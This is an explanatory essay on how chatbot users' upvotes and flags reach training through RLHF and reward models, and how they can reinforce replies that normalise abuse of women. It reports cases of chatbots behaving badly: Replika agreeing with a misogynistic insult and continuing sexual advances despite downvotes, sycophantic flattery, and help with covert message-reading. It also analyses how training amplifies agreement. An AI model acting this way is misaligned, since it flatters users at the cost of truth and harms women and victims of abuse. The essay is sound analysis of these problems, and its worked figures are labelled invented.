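# How user ratings and flags should count when chatbots are trained to avoid harmful replies

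## How users' ratings reach a chatbot's training

Most chatbots let people rate replies with a thumbs-up or heart for one they like, or a thumbs-down for one they don't. Users can also submit a *flag*, which is a report that a reply is offensive, unsafe or against the rules. Companies count these clicks, and some train later versions of the chatbot on them. An *approval signal* is any sign that a user liked a reply, including less direct signs than a click, such as carrying on with the conversation.

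Training on these signals pulls a chatbot towards whatever its users like. This is usually the aim, but it becomes a problem when a fair number of users like replies that go along with abuse.

Replika, an app released in 2017, offers adults an artificial friend, partner or mentor to talk to. In one recorded exchange, a user wrote "women are bitches" and Replika replied, "They sure are." The app also lets users upvote any reply or mark it as offensive. If that user liked the answer and upvoted it, the company would have a vote in favour of agreeing with an insult to women. It would then have to decide whether to count that vote as much as a vote for a good joke, count it less, or ignore it.

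McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, take the exchange from Claire Boine's 2023 study of AI companions and European law. (They quote the reply in two wordings, the other being "they absolutely are".) Nobody has shown that upvotes taught Replika to answer this way. The company says it originally trained its model on open web data, where agreement with that sentence is easy to find, so the model could have picked up the habit there without any user ratings. Every study of Replika that McGlynn and colleagues collected uses data from 2023 or earlier, so the exchange is a clear example of the kind of reply at issue but doesn't show how the app answers today.

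### Normalising replies

McGlynn and colleagues sort the ways a chatbot can play a part in violence against women and girls into four types. In *chatbot-driven* abuse, the chatbot starts the abuse, as when a companion app sends a user unwanted sexual messages. In *chatbot-enabled* abuse, the chatbot helps a user who means to harm somebody, for instance by giving advice on stalking a particular person. In *chatbot-simulated* abuse, the user and chatbot write a roleplay scene together, such as one of rape or incest. *Chatbot-normalising* abuse covers replies that condone, excuse or trivialise violence. The types overlap, since a chatbot that helps a stalker also normalises stalking.

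The Replika exchange falls under normalising. McGlynn and colleagues expect their typology to apply to other harms, and the idea of normalising generalises easily. A *normalising reply* endorses, excuses or trivialises abuse, or lets it pass as ordinary, without necessarily breaking a law or a content rule.

A chatbot's explicit endorsement of derogatory language is much easier to recognise than its silence. For example, a user might call his ex-girlfriend something vile while asking for help with a text message, and the chatbot might simply help with the message. The reply would contain nothing offensive, so a user who wanted to flag it would have nothing to point to. McGlynn and colleagues count a failure to challenge derogatory language as implicit normalising, and they think much of the normalising that chatbots do takes this form. They mostly discuss explicit examples, which they chose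 because existing research had recorded them and anyone can identify them.

People can reasonably disagree about how far a chatbot's silence should count against it. A chatbot that objected to every coarse word would be tiresome. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, treated forming opinions as part of personal autonomy and told the model to support a user's explorations without trying to influence the conclusions. McGlynn and colleagues worry that this may keep a model quiet when a user says something misogynistic. Endorsement of such remarks is a better test case for how to count users' votes, because hardly anybody defends it.

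Laws and content rules mostly miss both. A single remark of this sort is generally lawful, and the harm, if McGlynn and colleagues are right, builds up over many conversations. A company's rule on sexual violence may ban images of it but allow a sentence that trivialises rape. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) trained to enforce that rule will allow the sentence too. Where no rule catches a reply, users' votes may be the only judgement of it the company receives.

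Some normalising replies, though, don't come from agreeing with the user. Sarah Wyer and Sue Black, whose study McGlynn and colleagues cite, gave an older OpenAI model the opening words "why are women so", and it produced a passage that dismissed rape as a minor matter for the average woman. No user had expressed a view for the model to agree with. The most likely source is the text the model first learned from, and giving upvotes less weight would not have prevented the reply.

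*Invisible No More* supplies much of the vocabulary here. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, paid for the project, which ran for five months from November 2025. The six authors reviewed literature and law, interviewed 15 experts (from organisations working on violence against women, from technology, and from law and regulation) and presented a draft to a workshop of people from the same groups. They did not interview victims because they lacked the time and money to do it safely. To study the companies, they read published documents such as terms of service, safety blogs and model specifications, but they had no access to internal data. Where they report that a company has no safeguard on its feedback, they have therefore established only that the company has not published one.

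Their literature search turned up 2,345 studies, and they kept 16: 12 academic studies and 4 reports from bodies such as UNESCO. Only 5 of the 12 were peer-reviewed, and 6 were about Replika. They read the small share of studies kept as a sign that AI research fails even to recognise violence against women as a harm. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because their search paired words like "chatgpt" and "chatbot" with words like "harm" and "dependence", which brings in many papers on other subjects. They also excluded work on men's abuse of chatbots, which bears directly on which users vote and which replies they vote for. Still, 12 academic studies are few, and anyone who asks how votes on such replies affect training has to rely on research about feedback in general.

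### From the button to the model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text to predict what comes next. After this first stage, called pre-training, the model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be useful or decent. Developers then adjust it in a second stage, called post-training, which draws on people's judgements. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

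In the form that Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe, the model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person decides which is better according to some criteria. The developer collects many such choices and trains a second model to predict them. This second model is the *reward model*. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a number, r. A common way to fit it treats the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B as

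P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two replies have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because without one the chatbot tends to produce replies that score well but read badly.

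The people who make those comparisons are typically paid annotators, who compare two replies by stated criteria on prompts that the company chose. Users of a live app usually see one reply, in the middle of their own conversation, with no criteria beyond a word or two beside the button, and rate it only if they feel like it. ChatGPT has also let users compare replies. In May 2023 they could rate a regenerated reply as better or worse than the first, and by May 2024 they sometimes saw two replies side by side. Even when users compare replies, they differ from annotators in a more important way, because they are judging what the chatbot said to them rather than to somebody else.

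(Annotators are no neutral standard either. McGlynn and colleagues point out that they bring their own prejudices about gender and race to the labelling, and that companies' public documents often don't account for this. But a company can at least choose its annotators and tell them what to look for.)

The steps below show how the upvote on "They sure are" could reach the chatbot's training. Replika has not published its system in this much detail, so these are the steps that any such system needs in some form.

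According to Replika's current help pages, pressing a message brings up an upvote and a downvote, and a longer press adds "love", "offensive", "funny" and "meaningless". Replika tells users to upvote when a message made sense and they liked it. This combines two judgements in one click, though a reply such as "They sure are" can make sense as an answer without the user liking it.

The company then logs the rating. A thumbs-up alone is useless for training, so the company has to store it with the reply and enough of the conversation to show what the reply was answering. This context matters a great deal for normalising replies. "They sure are" is harmless on its own and becomes an endorsement only when read with the user's message, so a later check that leaves out that message will fail to flag the reply.

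Then somebody has to decide what the logged click stands for and turn it into a labelled example. The simplest scheme scores an upvote as 1 and a downvote as 0, with an "offensive" flag as another 0 or perhaps something heavier. The company could also drop the example, reduce its weight, or send it to a person for review. If it does none of these, it has chosen to count the vote like any other.

The labelled example is used to train a reward model. If the labels come from single clicks, the model learns to predict how likely a user is to upvote a given reply in a given conversation. One vote barely changes its scores, but thousands of similar votes do. They also affect the scores of replies that no user has rated, since a reward model is only useful if it can score new text. If it has learned that agreeing with insults to women earns upvotes, it may well give high scores to agreeing with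 insults to another group. A company can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot to imitate upvoted replies, which pushes the chatbot in the same direction.

In the last step, the company trains the chatbot on the scores and releases the new version to everyone, including people who would never have upvoted that reply. The Replika team wrote in an older blog post that votes and labels go into fine-tuning "our language model", the one underneath the app. This suggests that one user's votes can affect other people's companions, although Replika's help page invites users to "teach your Replika", which sounds as if only their own companion learns.

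McGlynn and colleagues place this process within a six-stage life cycle from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Users' ratings belong to the sixth stage, monitoring and updates after release, and then feed back into the model's training. By then the developer has already tried to train the model to behave well, and the ratings can strengthen or weaken that earlier work.

Users' feedback has improved a chatbot by this route in at least one documented case. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' feedback on non-factual replies with further labelled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. This shows that public feedback can be informative. The case is a favourable one, though, because users have their own reasons to complain about a false answer, while a user who insults women and gets agreement has no such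 reason.

### Three uses for one click

A company can do other things with a rating besides train on it.

A company can use ratings to compare versions of a model. In an A/B test, it gives some users one version and the rest another, then looks at which did better. Replika's blog post describes such tests and reports that models that performed poorly tended to draw more "meaningless" flags, while models that performed well tended to draw fewer "offensive" ones. After fine-tuning a model for safety, Replika's team first checked whether safe replies had become more likely, then ran A/B tests to see, among other things, whether users marked fewer replies as offensive.

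In an A/B test, users' votes help decide which version of a chatbot everyone gets, though they don't train either version. A company could remove every upvote from its reward model and still end up with a chatbot that goes along with abuse, if it chooses between versions by counting upvotes. Proposals to change the weight of ratings in training tend not to address this use of them.

A rating can also serve as a safety report. To report a ChatGPT reply, a user taps the thumbs-down, selects an issue, and picks "Safety or Legal concern". Ordinary complaints start with the same thumbs-down, and only the menu choice distinguishes them from safety reports. OpenAI says that its Model Quality team may review reported content and may apply filters or other mitigations, though the stated purpose is to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources.

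When a flag is used as an alert and a person reads it, that one flag can be enough to get a reply examined, however many other users enjoyed the reply. If the same flag goes into a reward model or an A/B test, it becomes one count against many. This is a strong reason to keep flags on popular replies out of the general tally, or at least to read them before adding them.

Alerts depend on users sending them, and the evidence that they do is a bit discouraging. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76 per cent had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63 per cent had rated a regenerated reply, and 29 per cent had written a comment. Most of those who had written comments wanted to improve the system's performance. A social or ethical concern about the output was the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful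 output when it launched ChatGPT. The sample was young, mostly male and unusually interested in AI, and the researchers don't claim that it represents ChatGPT's users. The survey also predates the present menus. But its findings are what one would expect when the buttons sit under an answer and are, in effect, for rating its quality.

### What companies disclose about ratings

Replika has given the fullest account, in an old, undated blog post whose plans McGlynn and colleagues place in 2023. In the post, the company confirms that it uses votes and flags both to train the model and to measure it, and concedes that upvotes can favour likability over accuracy. The method is less clear, because the team wrote both that it hoped to bring in more advanced RLHF and that it had already made a version of the approach work with user feedback. On its current help page, the company says only that feedback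 helps a Replika "learn and improve over time".

The post also describes a classifier that labels every message, from user or model, as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. The company uses it to filter out harmful candidate replies during training. This filter might or might not catch "They sure are". McGlynn and colleagues could not tell from the published material whether even the user's half of the exchange would count as unsafe or as an insult. They also could not find out how often users upvote misogynistic replies compared with flagging them, which would be the most useful figure to have.

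OpenAI has said that it trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, most prominently when explaining why it withdrew an excessively flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. It also uses safety classifiers to remove material such as sexual content involving minors from its training data. McGlynn and colleagues found that the public documents do not clearly define "harmful content", and suspect that the term may not cover misogynistic or controlling language. OpenAI's instructions for reporting a reply do not specify whether a safety report also becomes a training example.

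In March 2026, McGlynn and colleagues found less information about two other companies. xAI, the maker of Grok, lists human feedback among its reinforcement learning techniques, along with rewards for answers that a program can check and grading by another model. "Human feedback" could mean feedback from annotators, users or both. Character.AI, where people build characters and talk to them, confirms in its privacy policy that it trains its models on user data. It also has upvotes and downvotes, but its documents don't describe how the votes relate to the model's behaviour. If a company trains on conversations, an abusive chat can influence the model whether or not anyone voted on it.

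Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had similar feedback buttons when Cooper and Zafiroglu wrote in 2024. A button alone doesn't show how a company uses the feedback.

McGlynn and colleagues want companies to disclose whether and how they weigh safety signals against satisfaction signals, and which kinds of reply they refuse to reinforce however much users approve. They found no public information on any mechanism at Replika that stops upvotes from reinforcing normalising replies. Such a mechanism may exist without being public, since companies keep some details of their safeguards private to keep them effective and others for commercial reasons.

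## What flags and upvotes measure where abuse is common

Users can flag a normalising reply as well as upvote it, so flags might cancel out the votes of people who enjoy abuse. McGlynn and colleagues doubt it. Their argument takes up a few sentences in a case study of Replika, and it has three premises, the first of which they leave unstated:

1. Flags protect a chatbot only if users flag harmful replies more than they upvote them.
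2. Where misogyny is rife, users may not do so.
3. Nobody outside the company knows how often users do either.

The first premise applies only where companies count flags instead of reading them. Reading them takes staff, and companion apps have few. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned the makers of four of these apps about the three months to the end of September 2025. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, 16 of them moderators, and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated trust and safety staff, and Nomi had only seven employees. Companies this size probably count most flags without reading them, if they use them at all.

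### Who sees the reply

Flags became common on social media, where posts have an audience. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, describe the users who flag posts as "a volunteer corps of regulators". They discuss Caroline Criado-Perez, who persuaded the Bank of England in 2013 to put more women on banknotes and then received a large number of rape threats on Twitter. She complained that Twitter's reporting tools couldn't cope with abuse on that scale. More than 120,000 people signed a petition, and Twitter added a flag for individual tweets. All of this depended on Criado-Perez being able to see the threats.

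Chats with Replika are normally seen only by the user, not by targets of abuse or bystanders who might object. When a user writes "women are bitches" and Replika agrees, the only person who can flag the reply is the user who invited it.

This means the problem can arise even where misogyny isn't rife. On a forum, misogyny has to be widespread before most of the people who see a misogynistic post approve of it. In private chats it can be fairly rare, because a small group of users may prompt most of the normalising replies that an app produces and then cast most of the votes on them.

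Some people get a reply that normalises abuse without looking for one. A woman might describe a boyfriend who reads her messages, and the chatbot might tell her that jealousy is a sign of love. She has good reason to want a better answer, but if she believes this one, she won't flag it, and she may upvote it because it comforted her.

Some chatbot content is seen by people other than the user who created it. Character.AI lets users share the characters they build, so one user's violent character can turn up in the chats of another user, who may well object. The 47 reports that Chub AI received about child sexual abuse material also fit this pattern. All came from trusted flaggers, meaning people or organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content, and all concerned drawings. Outsiders can report a drawing if they can find it, but not a sentence in somebody else's conversation.

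Keeping chats private does make flags harder to misuse. Crawford and Gillespie describe Operation Smackdown, a campaign that began in 2007, in which bloggers angered by pro-Muslim videos on YouTube told their supporters which ones to flag as promoting terrorism. The bloggers published instructions and playlists, and a Twitter feed announced each day's target. A campaign like this needs a target that all its members can see. With a chatbot, members could still flag replies in their own chats, which is one reason to ask how far to trust each rater, but they couldn't gang up on a reply in a stranger's chat.

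### What a flag leaves out

Crawford and Gillespie note that even on public posts, flags generally amount to a tiny fraction of views, and that nobody can tell what the other viewers' silence means. Some approved of the post. Others were offended but didn't bother to flag it, didn't know they were supposed to, or thought it would make no difference. Some may even have found the post offensive but believed it should stay up. A company that reads silence as consent will therefore underestimate how many people object.

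The buttons also limit what users can express. Replika's labels include "offensive" and "funny", so a user who enjoys a joke about rape can mark it "funny". But a user who thinks a reply gave polite but bad advice about a controlling partner has to choose between "offensive", "meaningless" and a plain downvote, and the company can't learn from any of these what was wrong.

Flags on single messages are also poorly suited to harm that develops over a whole conversation. McGlynn and colleagues point out that a long roleplay can add up to a clear simulation of abuse even though each message in it would pass a filter. Their point is about automatic moderation, but it also applies to user flags, because there may be no single message for a user to flag.

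Chatbot makers could design better feedback buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined the feedback tools of 32 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and six features from eBay, which collaborated on the research. The common faults they found included hard-to-find tools and unclear terms. They did not measure how many complaints companies miss because of these faults. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) makes a similar criticism of social media, where it says flags are often designed without adequate attention to the people who rely on them.

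A better flag button won't help much if users expect flagging to achieve nothing. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, recruited from Reddit communities devoted to the subject. The interviewees described companies that deflected responsibility for harm, and they mostly dealt with harm by regulating their own use. They also had to cope with the stigma of having an AI companion, which might well discourage users from sending an intimate conversation to the company for inspection. Interviews with 20 articulate enthusiasts can't show how common this is, but people who care this much about these products would probably complain more readily than most.

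In 2026, eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. Among those who had ever felt bad because of an AI companion or assistant, only 4 per cent told it so every time and 6 per cent most times, while 35 per cent did some of the time. Typing a complaint into a chat is easier than filing a report, so the share who report is probably even smaller.

### How common abuse is

McGlynn and colleagues give no figure for how much misogyny Replika's users send. Studies of other chatbots give some figures, but how high these are depends heavily on how the researchers chose their samples.

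For *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 user messages from conversations with three systems, with at least three students labelling each message. In 27 per cent of cases, at least one student labelled the message abusive. For Alana v2, a voice chatbot with a female name that Amazon's Alexa users could talk to in 2017 and 2018, the figure was 35 per cent.

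The researchers deliberately sought out abuse in two of the three systems, so these percentages are not estimates of how common it is in ordinary use. For Alana v2 and for ELIZA, a rule-based imitation of a psychotherapist, they grouped conversations by how many sentences matched a list of swear words and hate terms. They then drew messages at random from each group, including groups in which up to a quarter of the sentences matched. The third system, CarbonBot, tried to sell people carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger, and it had so few conversations that they labelled everything. Only 6.7 per cent of the labels for CarbonBot were abusive, against 27 per cent for Alana v2 and 21 per cent for ELIZA. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in abuse, since CarbonBot had a practical purpose and no apparent gender, but much of it presumably comes from the sampling.

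The definition of abuse was also broad. Its mildest grade covered messages that were impolite but "still conversational". Earlier research that Cercas Curry and colleagues cite had put the abusive share of user messages at 5 to 30 per cent.

More than half of the abuse in *ConvAbuse* was sexist or sexually harassing, which supports the concern about misogyny. But 92 per cent of the abuse was aimed at the chatbot itself. Calling the chatbot Alana a bitch is different from saying that all women are bitches, and the chatbot might fail differently in each case. It might take the first insult in good humour, or agree with the second.

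A second sample comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, report that crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of users' messages in a subset of conversations with the chatbot to be poor, and 42 per cent of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate. That is about 13 per cent of all users' messages in the subset. The team doesn't explain how it chose the subset. For its experiment, crowdworkers labelled 527 messages from 81 conversations, few enough that a handful of determined users could shift the result a lot. "Rude or inappropriate" also covers much besides misogyny.

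Both samples predate ChatGPT. The newer figures from eSafety's survey measure what children remember chatbots saying. Of the children who had used an AI companion or assistant, 4 per cent said it had suggested that it was okay to do something that might upset or hurt somebody else, and 3 per cent said it had made an offensive, mean or unfair remark about their own gender, race, religion or similar characteristics. The 3 per cent figure doesn't cover remarks about other groups, such as an insult about girls that a boy laughed at.

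So abusive messages are common enough that an app with millions of users will receive many of them. None of these studies shows how the senders vote. The BlenderBot sample contained no ratings from the users themselves, and the annotators of *ConvAbuse* labelled the users' messages, not the chatbots' replies. Estimating the effect of abuse on training from the amount of abuse therefore requires assumptions about votes.

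### When upvotes outnumber flags

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that some users, the seekers, want a normalising reply. When they get one, they upvote it 5 per cent of the time and flag it 0.5 per cent of the time. Everybody else upvotes such a reply 1 per cent of the time and flags it 10 per cent of the time. If the app shows normalising replies 10,000 times, the totals depend on who sees them:

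| Share of showings that go to seekers | Upvotes | Flags | Flags counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 525 | 2,625 |
| 70% | 380 | 335 | 1,675 |
| 90% | 460 | 145 | 725 |
| 96% | 484 | 88 | 440 |

Upvotes outweigh flags once seekers make up more than two thirds of the people who see the reply. If the company counts each flag five times, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent.

The same calculation works for any other rates. Let s be the seekers' share of showings and w the weight of a flag. Let u₁ and f₁ be the rates at which seekers upvote and flag, and u₂ and f₂ the rates for everybody else. As long as w·f₁ is less than u₁, upvotes win when

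s / (1 − s) > (w·f₂ − u₂) / (u₁ − w·f₁)

With a weight of 1, the right-hand side is 0.09 / 0.045, or 2, which gives the threshold of two thirds. With a weight of 5, it is 0.49 / 0.025, or 19.6, which gives 95 per cent. With a weight of 10, the seekers' rare flags cancel all their upvotes, so no number of seekers can change the result. A weight of 10 is a solution only under the assumption that one seeker in 200 flags a reply that he or she wanted.

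The assumption that other users flag 10 per cent of the time matters even more, and it seems too high given how few people flag anything. If flags and upvotes count equally and other users flag only 2 per cent of the time, upvotes outnumber flags once seekers account for more than 18 per cent of showings. If other users flag 1 per cent of the time, they flag no more often than they upvote, so any seekers at all will make upvotes outnumber flags. At that 1 per cent rate, counting each flag five times raises the threshold to about 62 per cent.

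Seekers can account for two thirds of the showings of normalising replies even if they are a far smaller share of all users. If one user in 20 is a seeker, seekers reach two thirds when each of them receives 38 times as many normalising replies as another user does. A person who insults women most evenings could easily receive that many more than someone who uses the app to practise Spanish. To reach the 95 per cent threshold, each seeker would have to receive about 370 times as many, so the heavier weight makes a real difference.

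App-wide totals can also mislead, because a reward model scores a reply in the context of its conversation. When a user has just insulted women, nearly everyone voting in that conversation may be a seeker. The reward model could then learn that agreement is a good answer to an insult, even if normalising replies get more flags than upvotes across the app.

### The cost of heavier flags

A flag records that somebody objected, and people object to harmless things. Crawford and Gillespie open with a picture of two men kissing, a still from the soap opera *EastEnders*, which Facebook removed after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. Facebook later reinstated it and apologised. Microsoft's *Pattern 15C*, guidance for designers of AI products, recommends letting users flag each output but warns that the flags may spread prejudice, for example from people who find images of same-sex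 couples offensive. It advises designers to have a policy for acting on flags that accounts for such bias.

This matters for misogyny because the users who like a normalising reply may take offence at a better one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chatbot challenges the insult instead of agreeing with it. Seekers flag the challenge 3 per cent of the time and upvote it 0.5 per cent of the time, while other users flag it 0.5 per cent of the time and upvote it 3 per cent of the time. If seekers are 90 per cent of the audience, 10,000 showings of the challenge bring 75 upvotes and 275 flags. If the company scores replies by subtracting flags from upvotes, the normalising reply scores +315 and the challenge −200. If it counts each flag five times, the scores are −265 and −1,300.

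Both replies now have negative scores, but training favours whichever reply scores higher, and the normalising reply's lead has doubled. The negative scores might mislead the company into thinking its flags are working. Where seekers are half of the audience, the same rates give the challenging reply the higher score at either flag weight. Giving flags more weight therefore amplifies the audience's judgement, and helps only if most of the audience objects to the right things.

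### The figures that nobody has published

A company could settle most of this from its own records. It would draw a random sample of replies, including those that nobody rated, have trained people identify those that normalise abuse, and look up how often users upvoted and flagged them. A sample of only flagged replies would miss the ones that users enjoyed or ignored.

The eSafety report comes closest to supplying such figures, though still not very close, and its figures are for companies other than Replika. It gives the number of user reports worldwide from July to September 2025 that each company confirmed as breaches of its terms of service. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. Chai confirmed 504, 8 and 28 in the same categories. Nomi confirmed none about pornography and two in each of the other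 categories.

These counts don't come with a total number of harmful replies, so they can't show what share users reported. They don't cover misogyny or upvotes. Because eSafety asked for confirmed breaches, the counts would also leave out most normalising replies, which often break no rule, even if users had reported many of them. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all told eSafety that they fine-tuned models on their users' conversations, with some filtering for sexual exploitation or self-harm.

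### Comparing whole models by their flags

Flags may be more useful for comparing models than for judging individual replies. Replika's team found that its better models tended to draw fewer "offensive" flags in A/B tests, but it also acknowledges that positive feedback doesn't always reflect how safe a particular reply is.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that users flag only one harmful reply in 50. Flags are then very poor labels for single replies, because 98 per cent of harmful replies go unflagged. They can still be used to compare two versions of the chatbot if the company assigns users to the versions at random. If 3 per cent of one version's replies are harmful and 2 per cent of the other's are, then over a million replies each, the first receives about 600 flags and the second about 400, which ranks them correctly. Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of seekers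 and other users, so the same reluctance to flag affects both. Mistaken flags also do little to distort the comparison, provided that both versions receive them at the same rate.

Comparing versions by their flags becomes unreliable when the versions differ in the kind of harm they do. Suppose users flag 10 per cent of unwanted sexual messages but only 1.5 per cent of normalising replies, because most of the people who see those replies are seekers. An old version sends 2,000 unwanted sexual messages and 5,000 normalising replies, which bring 200 and 75 flags. A new version halves the sexual messages and doubles the normalising replies, which bring 100 and 150 flags. The total falls from 275 flags to 250, so the new version looks safer although it has produced 4,000 more harmful replies. An agreeable chatbot could plausibly develop in this way, upsetting fewer users while going along with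 more of what they say.

Replika's evidence isn't detailed enough to rule this out. The team gives no numbers and doesn't break the flags down by kind of reply. It also doesn't explain what made a model "high-performing", so users' ratings may have been part of the definition. But the team ran a separate check for safe replies, which could catch a rise in normalising replies if the company's definition of "safe" excludes them.

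### Downvotes with no visible effect

Unwanted sexual messages from a chatbot harm the user who receives them, so users have a strong motive to object. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied what happened when Replika's users objected.

The researchers, at Drexel University, collected 154,315 reviews of Replika from the US version of the Google Play Store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and long reviews and kept the 35,105 that a program classed as negative. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human annotators rejected 240 of those, leaving 800. The researchers may have missed some complaints, because nobody read all the reviews the language model passed over.

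In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described sexual behaviour that persisted despite their objections. In 85, they described failures of the app's safety measures, which included votes and reports, commands such as "stop", and the setting that makes Replika a friend or sibling rather than a lover. One reviewer complained that Replika kept trying to start a relationship "regardless of how often I downvote". (The researchers reworded the reviews to protect users' privacy, so the phrase may not be the reviewer's own.)

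These users used the votes as intended, and as far as they could see, nothing changed. Their complaints show that a correct signal from a motivated user can fail, but they don't establish how often downvotes fail. People whose downvotes worked had less reason to write an angry review, and Namvarpour and colleagues don't give a separate count for votes.

There are several possible reasons. A downvote used in training can't affect the chatbot until the company releases a new version, so users won't see a change in the next message even if the system works. Some users wanted sexual messages and presumably upvoted them, so they may have outvoted those who complained. One reviewer blamed other people's conversations for turning the AI into a pervert. Some reviewers also thought the company had a financial reason to keep the behaviour. In 93 reviews, users complained that the chatbot made romantic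 or sexual advances and then prompted them to buy a subscription.

The timing of the complaints doesn't show which explanation is right. Replika's chief executive said that by August 2021 the app was using its own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the change to a less constrained model may have contributed to a rise in complaints, but they can't separate the feedback's effect from the model's. In the autumn of 2022, complaints surged again when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, including erotic ones. They peaked that December at just under 3 per cent of the month's reviews. Complaints fell markedly in 2023, after Italy's data protection authority barred the app from using Italians' personal data and the company restricted erotic roleplay.

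## Why approval rewards agreement, including agreement with abuse

People tend to like replies that take their side. If they upvote those replies, a reward model trained on the votes learns to score agreement highly. The chatbot then agrees more often with everybody, including users whose opinions are abusive.

Replika concedes that upvotes can favour "likability over accuracy" and warns that its model may then respond positively to things users say out of anger or curiosity, or to manipulate or abuse it. This admission is some evidence of the problem because the company could see its own data, but its blog post gives no figures. Replika also attributes the problem to its model being meant to align with whoever is talking to it, so a version trained without upvotes might also agree too much.

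Users approve of a chatbot taking their side, so "agreement" is a slightly loose word for what they reward. The same post says that when a user types "I'm not good enough", Replika sometimes agrees, and hardly anyone would upvote that. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the opposite case in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. A user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but is still welcome. Usually, though, the easiest way to take someone's side is to agree with what they just said.

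### Sycophancy, compliance and normalising

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less truthful or less safe. Approval affects sycophancy, compliance with harmful requests, and normalising replies in different ways, though people often conflate them.

Suppose a user shares a dull poem he is proud of, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. This is sycophancy, and training on user approval rewards it directly because the user likes the flattery.

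Now suppose he asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing, and the chatbot tells him. It has complied with a harmful request, but it doesn't have to agree with him, and could even call the plan wrong while explaining how to carry it out. Approval rewards the reply for being useful and penalises a refusal.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his girlfriend made him hit her, and it replies that everyone has a breaking point. This reply normalises the violence, and whether approval rewards it depends on who reads it. He would probably like it, but his girlfriend might not if she described the same evening and got the same answer.

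The reply "They sure are" is sycophantic and normalises abuse, though the user hasn't requested anything. User approval is most dangerous as a training signal for replies like this, because the user enjoys the part that does the harm.

### How training amplifies a preference

A mild preference among voters can produce a large change in a chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In their idealised version of RLHF, training changes the chance of each reply according to its score, r:

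new chance ∝ old chance × e^(β·r)

Here β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A heavy penalty for straying from the original model means a small β.

In the simplest case, every agreeing reply gets one score and every other reply gets another. If agreement leads by a gap g, then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β·g)

Suppose a model agrees with a certain insult 10 per cent of the time, and agreeing scores one point higher than not agreeing, so about 73 per cent of voters prefer it. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 23 per cent of the time. With β at 3, it agrees 69 per cent of the time, even though the voters' preferences are the same.

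If the original model never agreed with the insult, the formula keeps the probability of agreement at zero. Earlier safety training therefore gives some protection, but much less if the model still agrees occasionally. With the same one-point gap and β at 5, a model that originally agreed one time in a hundred would end up agreeing 60 per cent of the time.

Real replies vary in score, and Shapira and colleagues show that under gentle training the average gap between agreeing and correcting replies determines whether agreement becomes more or less common. Suppose ten agreeing replies each compete with the same correction. For nine of them, 60 per cent of people prefer the agreeing reply, and for the tenth, a vile one, only 1 per cent do. The nine lead by 0.4 points each and the tenth trails by 4.6, so agreement is slightly behind on average, and gentle training makes it rarer. A strong enough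 objection to the worst replies can therefore outweigh a mild liking for the rest, but in a private chat the people who would object that strongly rarely see the reply.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

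These reward models scored truthful answers higher more often than not. But raters can look up the correct answer to a factual question, and they have no correct answer to look up when the text is an insult to women.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer a reply that repeats it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the bias would be worse in ratings from live apps, where the rater and the user are always the same person.

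In theory, developers could fix this simply by subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with something false. In the simplest case, a penalty equal to the gap cancels the effect exactly. But the developer would need a program that reliably detects agreement, and Shapira and colleagues concede that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement. Any such program would have difficulty detecting agreement when a chatbot quietly helps with an abusive text message.

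### Whether people prefer agreement

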